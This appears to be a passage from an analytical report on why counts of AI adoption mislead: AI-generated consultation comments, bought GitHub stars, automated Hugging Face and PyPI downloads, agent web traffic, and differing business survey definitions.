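Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, says this appears to be the first such campaign driven by an AI-backed system. In *Income tax sets another state record for most unpopular bill*, the Washington Senate Republican Caucus rejected the claim as insulting to people who had signed in. A sign-in is little more than a name and a position, so an ordinary script could fill in the form as well as a language model. Even if every name was real, the count covers only people who chose to sign in. The 100,000 entries are therefore good evidence of an organised opposition, but they don't reliably measure what Washington's voters think.

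### The consultation on AI policy

The same caution applies to consultations about AI. In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should include. The White House (2025) published the replies and said their "huge volume" reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI. The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank, put the number at 10,068, used AI to extract the recommendations and built a searchable database of them. *AI in every home*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared the comments with the White House's priorities.

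Nobody appears to have published a check of who or what wrote the 10,068 comments. This is a serious problem for anyone who cites the total as a measure of public interest or counts how many people asked for a particular policy. It hardly affects people searching the database for good ideas, because a proposal can be useful whoever wrote it.

An easy first check would be to run Pangram's paid detector on the longer comments. It should produce about one false alarm among them if it works as well as it did on old web pages. But this would measure only the share of machine-written text, and discarding the flagged comments could exclude heavy users of AI, as it could in a poll. Finding false names would still require contacting a random sample of the people named on the comments.

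### What new rules would change

The cases so far differ in whether the name is false, whether a language model wrote the text, or both.

| | Text by people or simple software | Text by a language model, wholly or partly |
|---|---|---|
| The named person sent it | Template comments on the hydrogen tax credit | Declared AI use on digital assets; probably the Embratel filing |
| The named person did not send it or does not exist | Millions of net neutrality comments in 2017 | Alleged in Southern California, but not shown |

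California's new law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, targets the bottom right cell. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) bans knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments unless they submit far more than an ordinary person would. If Clevinger's denial is true, the ban would probably not have covered his campaign, even if every name was false, because simple mail software does not meet the law's definition of AI. Fraud laws might still apply. Environmental groups have asked prosecutors to investigate, but no prosecutor had opened a formal case when Takemura wrote.

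The law also lets agencies use verification tools to look for AI content. But according to the committee's analysis, these tools are for images, audio and video from the largest AI companies' own systems, so they would not help with emails. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected that officials might wrongly dismiss a real person as a machine. They also warned that checking would intrude on privacy, since Californians can comment at local meetings without giving their real names.

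The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill drafted in June for Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana, would require federal agencies to check, as far as possible, that a human is submitting each electronic comment. Agencies would have to label mass comments, and could publish one example with the number of similar submissions instead of posting them all. Under an explicit provision, the bill would not affect how agencies consider mass comments.

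Checking that commenters are human would stop simple scripts, but not a worker who pastes in comments under other people's names. Publishing the number of similar submissions could make matters worse, because readers may treat "20,000 similar submissions" as a vote count, and false names would inflate it. The bill's most useful provision for researchers may be a GAO report, due two years after enactment, on how common computer-generated comments are. The bill covers only federal agencies, so it would not have applied in Southern California.

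Identity checks target false names, and the Southern California agency is considering human verification for all comments. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* discusses milder versions, such as asking for a postcode or confirming a person's identity and then publishing the comment anonymously. Anyone with a list of names and addresses can easily fake a postcode. Stricter checks are harder to fake, but they could put off carers, shift workers and disabled people, who benefit most from being able to comment online.

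A badly designed check can exclude genuine comments. If the agency had counted only emails whose senders confirmed them when asked, about 230 of the 20,000 would have remained at the rate it observed in its experiment (2 in 172). Many of the discarded emails might have been genuine. A link that people must click immediately after commenting would presumably exclude far fewer genuine comments.

Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote California's law, is most concerned about a problem that identity checks would not solve. He argues that writing to the government used to take some effort, and that officials could tell from this effort how much people cared. A British service called Objector now drafts objections to building projects for anyone who is upset about one. Its users and their opinions are real, but a planning office can no longer judge from many detailed letters how strongly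 the neighbours feel.

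## Visits, downloads and stars as measures of adoption

Some public counters of AI adoption are even easier to manipulate than a consultation. On GitHub, any user can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. Programmers use star counts to choose between similar tools, and investors use them to judge startups. A web search turns up about a dozen sellers of stars.

He, Kapravelos and colleagues searched all of GitHub for bought stars in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (2024), which they revised for a conference in April 2026. They also count as fake the stars that users swap or give in return for a gift.

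### Finding bought stars

The StarScout program looked for two patterns in a public archive of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which contains 326 million stars.

Among other signs of fake stars, StarScout looks for throwaway accounts. Such an account stars a single project, does at most one other thing there on the same day and never appears again. Real newcomers do this too, but sellers rarely sell fewer than 50 stars, so StarScout ignores these accounts unless at least 50 of them starred the same project.

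The other pattern arises because sellers reuse their accounts and have to deliver on time, so the same accounts star the same customers' projects within short periods. StarScout searches for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects in which every project got stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. The algorithm comes from Facebook, which used it to find fake likes.

Fake accounts also star famous projects, apparently to look normal. To avoid accusing those projects, the team kept only projects that had received more than 50 suspected stars in a single month, and only if these made up over half of that month's stars. Suspected stars also had to exceed 10% of all the project's stars.

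StarScout found 6.0 million suspected fake stars, about 1.8% of the total. After the last filter, 18,617 projects, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars remained. In July 2024, the worst month, one in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars had run a fake-star campaign, so someone looking for rising projects that month would have found fake popularity far more often than they would expect from the overall 1.8% share.

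Nobody outside GitHub can prove that a particular star is fake, so He and colleagues tested the program indirectly. It flagged 81% of the projects in a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed. By January 2025, 90% of the projects it had identified were gone from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. This is good evidence that the program finds malware, but weaker evidence about the projects that survived, which include the AI startups. They do not name these projects because some may be innocent.

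### Who bought stars, and whether it worked

Most of the deleted projects had names that promised pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and the team infers that they were mainly meant to spread malware. The team then read the pages of about 580 of the 1,783 projects still online. Of these, 23% were spam or phishing and 17% were AI projects, the next largest category. Many of the AI projects were startups' products or accompanied academic papers. Scaling up the samples gives roughly 280 surviving AI projects, or 1.5% of the 18,617, though some of the deleted ones may have involved AI too.

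Buying stars was associated with little extra real attention. In the team's statistical model, a 10% increase in bought stars was associated with about 0.7% more real stars the next month, compared with 3.6% more for a 10% increase in real stars. After two months, the link with bought stars turned slightly negative. The model can't establish cause, because a careless developer might both buy stars and neglect the software.

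An experiment by Shen and Sood (2026), *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, avoids that problem. In May 2023 they chose 100 of 622 new Python packages at random and asked people they knew to star them. They also bought 50 stars each for 25 of the 100. Downloads of the starred packages did not rise detectably over the following months. With only 25 packages in the bought group, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, and commercial campaigns are often larger. But if bought stars attract few users, they make star counts a worse guide to adoption, because they raise the count without adding much use.

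### AI agent frameworks in 2026

*Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) examined 808,042 stars given up to March 2026 to 15 frameworks for building AI agents, the kind of software that AI forecasters follow. It flagged a star if at least two of three things were true: the account was no more than a week old, its profile was empty, or the star arrived in an hour when the project gained 50 or more stars. The flagged share was 27.7% for Langflow, 16.8% for AutoGPT, 5.9% for OpenAI's framework and below 5% for the other twelve.

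The AutoGPT figure is not evidence that stars were bought. About 28% of the project's stars came from empty profiles and 61% arrived in busy hours, most of them when the project went viral in April 2023. If the two features were independent, 17% of the stars would have both, which is almost exactly the share that the test flagged.

Accounts no more than a week old gave Langflow 27% of its stars, compared with 3% for AutoGPT. The study does not claim that anyone bought stars, and suggests that news of IBM buying Langflow's parent company may have drawn newcomers. Langflow had about 147,000 stars to LangChain's 130,000, but removing the flagged stars would leave it with 106,000 and put it behind LangChain. LangChain also had 41 code contributors for every 1,000 stars, while Langflow had fewer than five.

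The same test would have missed the stars in Shen and Sood's experiment. The seller delivered them over several days from accounts about three weeks old, so they could have triggered only the empty-profile signal. The flagged shares are therefore neither upper nor lower limits on buying. Star buying has continued, according to InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending*, which reports that fake projects reach GitHub's popular lists with bought stars. It describes nine fakes that posed as Windows versions of AI tools such as FLUX and Qwen on November 30, 2026.

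### What counts as a download

Most developers of open AI models publish them on Hugging Face, and analysts use its download counts to compare companies and countries. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, usually a small settings file. This includes requests that only ask for information about the file, so a "download" may not transfer the model at all. For datasets, however, the site counts everything one internet address fetches within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*.

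Much of the repetition comes from ordinary software development. Teams use servers that rebuild and test a program whenever somebody changes its code, and these may download the same model or package each time. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests automatically download a small, little-used model called OPT-125M.

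Some of that team work at Hugging Face and could use its internal records. They counted at most one download per user per day, which removes most repeats. But a test server that downloads a model daily would still count 365 times a year, while a person who downloads it once and keeps it would count once. To reduce this distortion, they also ignored downloads of any model more than a year old, which removes many automated requests but also all real use of older models.

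Outsiders can see only the public totals. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that downloads of about 1,500 open language models rose sixfold in a year, to 2.04 billion by March 2026, and that Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the data up to July 10, 2025 but not from August on. This change in filtering coincides almost exactly with Chinese models taking the lead, and unfiltered spikes may have added to the growth since then.

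China leads in downloads and also in use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The Chinese share of text processed there by the leading open models rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. The size of the download lead is less certain, because small models are especially prone to automated downloads. In February 2026, six small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 series, with their compressed versions, had as many downloads as six rival organisations combined. Downloads can also understate use, since a company can download a model once and run it for thousands of customers.

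Neither study estimates what share of downloads is automated, and without that figure nobody can correct the totals. The totals can also change afterwards. A Hugging Face forum user reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) that the all-time download counts of three models had fallen by 4 to 10% in five days in June. Staff called it a known issue but gave no cause.

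AI agents now also generate requests. Hugging Face's *Designing the hf CLI* reports that about 39,500 people using the coding agent Claude Code had generated 48.6 million requests to the site since April 2026, roughly 1,200 each. Not all of these would count as downloads, but one person using an agent can evidently generate far more requests than one person using a browser.

PyPI, the official registry of Python packages, has a better-documented download counter. It logs which program made each download, so analysts can remove known mirrors, which are servers that copy the whole registry to serve it faster elsewhere. The figures still include downloads by test servers that use the normal installer, as well as deliberate inflation. In a second experiment, Shen and Sood wrote a script that downloaded 4,814 packages 100 times each, and the usual filter classified the downloads as human. This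 did not increase later downloads. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy et al., 2025) points to a ready-made tool for inflating download counts on npm, the equivalent registry for JavaScript.

### Visits by crawlers and agents

A website can count visits from its server logs or through an analytics service. Server logs record every request, including those from crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and AI training. Analytics services count the browsers that run a small script on the page, which leaves out simple crawlers. An AI agent that browses for its user often opens the page in a real browser and runs the script, so it can appear in both counts. If someone asks an agent to compare ten products, ten sites may each record a visitor.

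Logging in used to be a fair sign that a visitor was human, but agents now log in too. HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, classifies the agent traffic on its customers' sites by behaviour and by how the software identifies itself. In August 2026, 7.1% of agents' activity involved user accounts, up from 6.4% in July, and 2.1% involved checkout and payment. These are shares of agent activity, so they can't be used to correct a site's visit count. That would require agents' share of all visits to the site, which will differ greatly between a news archive, a shop and a chatbot's home page.

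### Sixty percent growth without new users

Suppose people download a model 800 times in one year and 800 times in the next, while automated downloads go from 200 to 800. The automated share has risen from 20% to 50%, and the counter from 1,000 to 1,600. It shows 60% growth, although people used the model no more than before. If human use stays the same and the automated share rises from *a* to *b*, the counter grows by a factor of

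(1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*),

which here is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

A forecaster who extends the trend will predict 2,560 downloads for the third year. With human use still flat, that forecast is right only if the automated share reaches 69%. If the share stays at 50%, there will be 1,600 downloads and the forecast will be 60% too high. A forecaster who assumes the automated share is still 20% will make a larger error on human downloads, the figure that matters for adoption, predicting 2,048 when there are 800.

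Very fast growth is harder to attribute to automation alone. For automation to have produced the entire sixfold rise in model downloads, the automated share of downloads would have had to climb from 20% to 87%.

### Surveys and payments

Businesses cannot volunteer for the US Census Bureau's survey on AI use. The Bureau contacts 200,000 of them every two weeks from a group of 1.2 million, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). The payments company Ramp counts how many businesses on its platform paid for an AI product in a given month. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figures with the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of individuals.

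| Whom it covers | What counts as adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses (Census, old question) | AI used to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | About 10%, late 2025 |
| US businesses (Census, new question) | AI used in any business function in the past two weeks | 17.3% in November 2025, 24.6% by early October 2026 |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | As above | 32%, November 2025 to January 2026 |
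| Individuals (Real-Time Population Survey) | Generative AI used for work | About 41%, November 2025 |
| More than 85,000 US businesses on Ramp | A payment for an AI product that month | 55.9%, September 2026 |

The first two rows show how much the definition can affect the rate. It jumped from about 10% to 18% when the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). The newer Census figures come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, and the weighted figure comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

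Late in 2025, the rate of AI use was 18% among businesses and 41% among individuals, a gap of 23 points. Weighting businesses by number of employees closes 14 of those points, because large companies use AI more and employ more people. Workers who use a chatbot without their employer reporting it could account for most of the rest. False answers could account for only a few points. If 6% of the people in the online survey said yes to everything, the true rate among individuals would be about 37% instead of 41%.

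The 31-point gap between Ramp and the Census Bureau in September 2026 also has ordinary explanations. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, the Census rate averaged 40.7% over the six surveys to early October, so even if all of Ramp's customers were that large, size would explain only 16 points. Much of the rest probably reflects the industries and kinds of company that choose a modern payments platform. Ramp also counts subscriptions that nobody uses, but it misses free tools, and counting those would widen the gap. Faking the figure would be expensive, since raising it by one point would require about 850 customers to buy AI products they would not otherwise have bought.

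Careless wording is a bigger risk. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI, but the title of the data series refers to Ramp businesses. By the Census measure, about a quarter of all businesses use it. Surveys of managers give higher figures still. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of firms used AI, based on nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which almost nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI, but 36% of them worked for companies with revenue above $1 billion.

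AI companies could produce better counts than any of these, because they see logins, payments and what each account does. OpenAI's figure of hundreds of millions of weekly ChatGPT users is one such count. But outsiders can't check how a company treats duplicate or automated accounts, and the company benefits from reporting a large number. Its total can also be far from actual use. For example, most of Moltbook's registered agents never posted.

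Official surveys can mislead as well. In September 2025, a widely shared chart of Census data appeared to show large companies' use of AI falling from about 14% to 12%. Five months later the figure was around 30%, but the Census Bureau had changed its question in the meantime, which accounts for an unknown part of the rise. The Bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026, because of an executive order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Forecasters should not treat a jump or dip in later surveys as a change in use until they know how businesses understood the new term.

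The Census survey also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in six months, so forecasters can use these expectations instead of extrapolating from past use. According to TechInformed, a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper compared the expectations with later use. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were.
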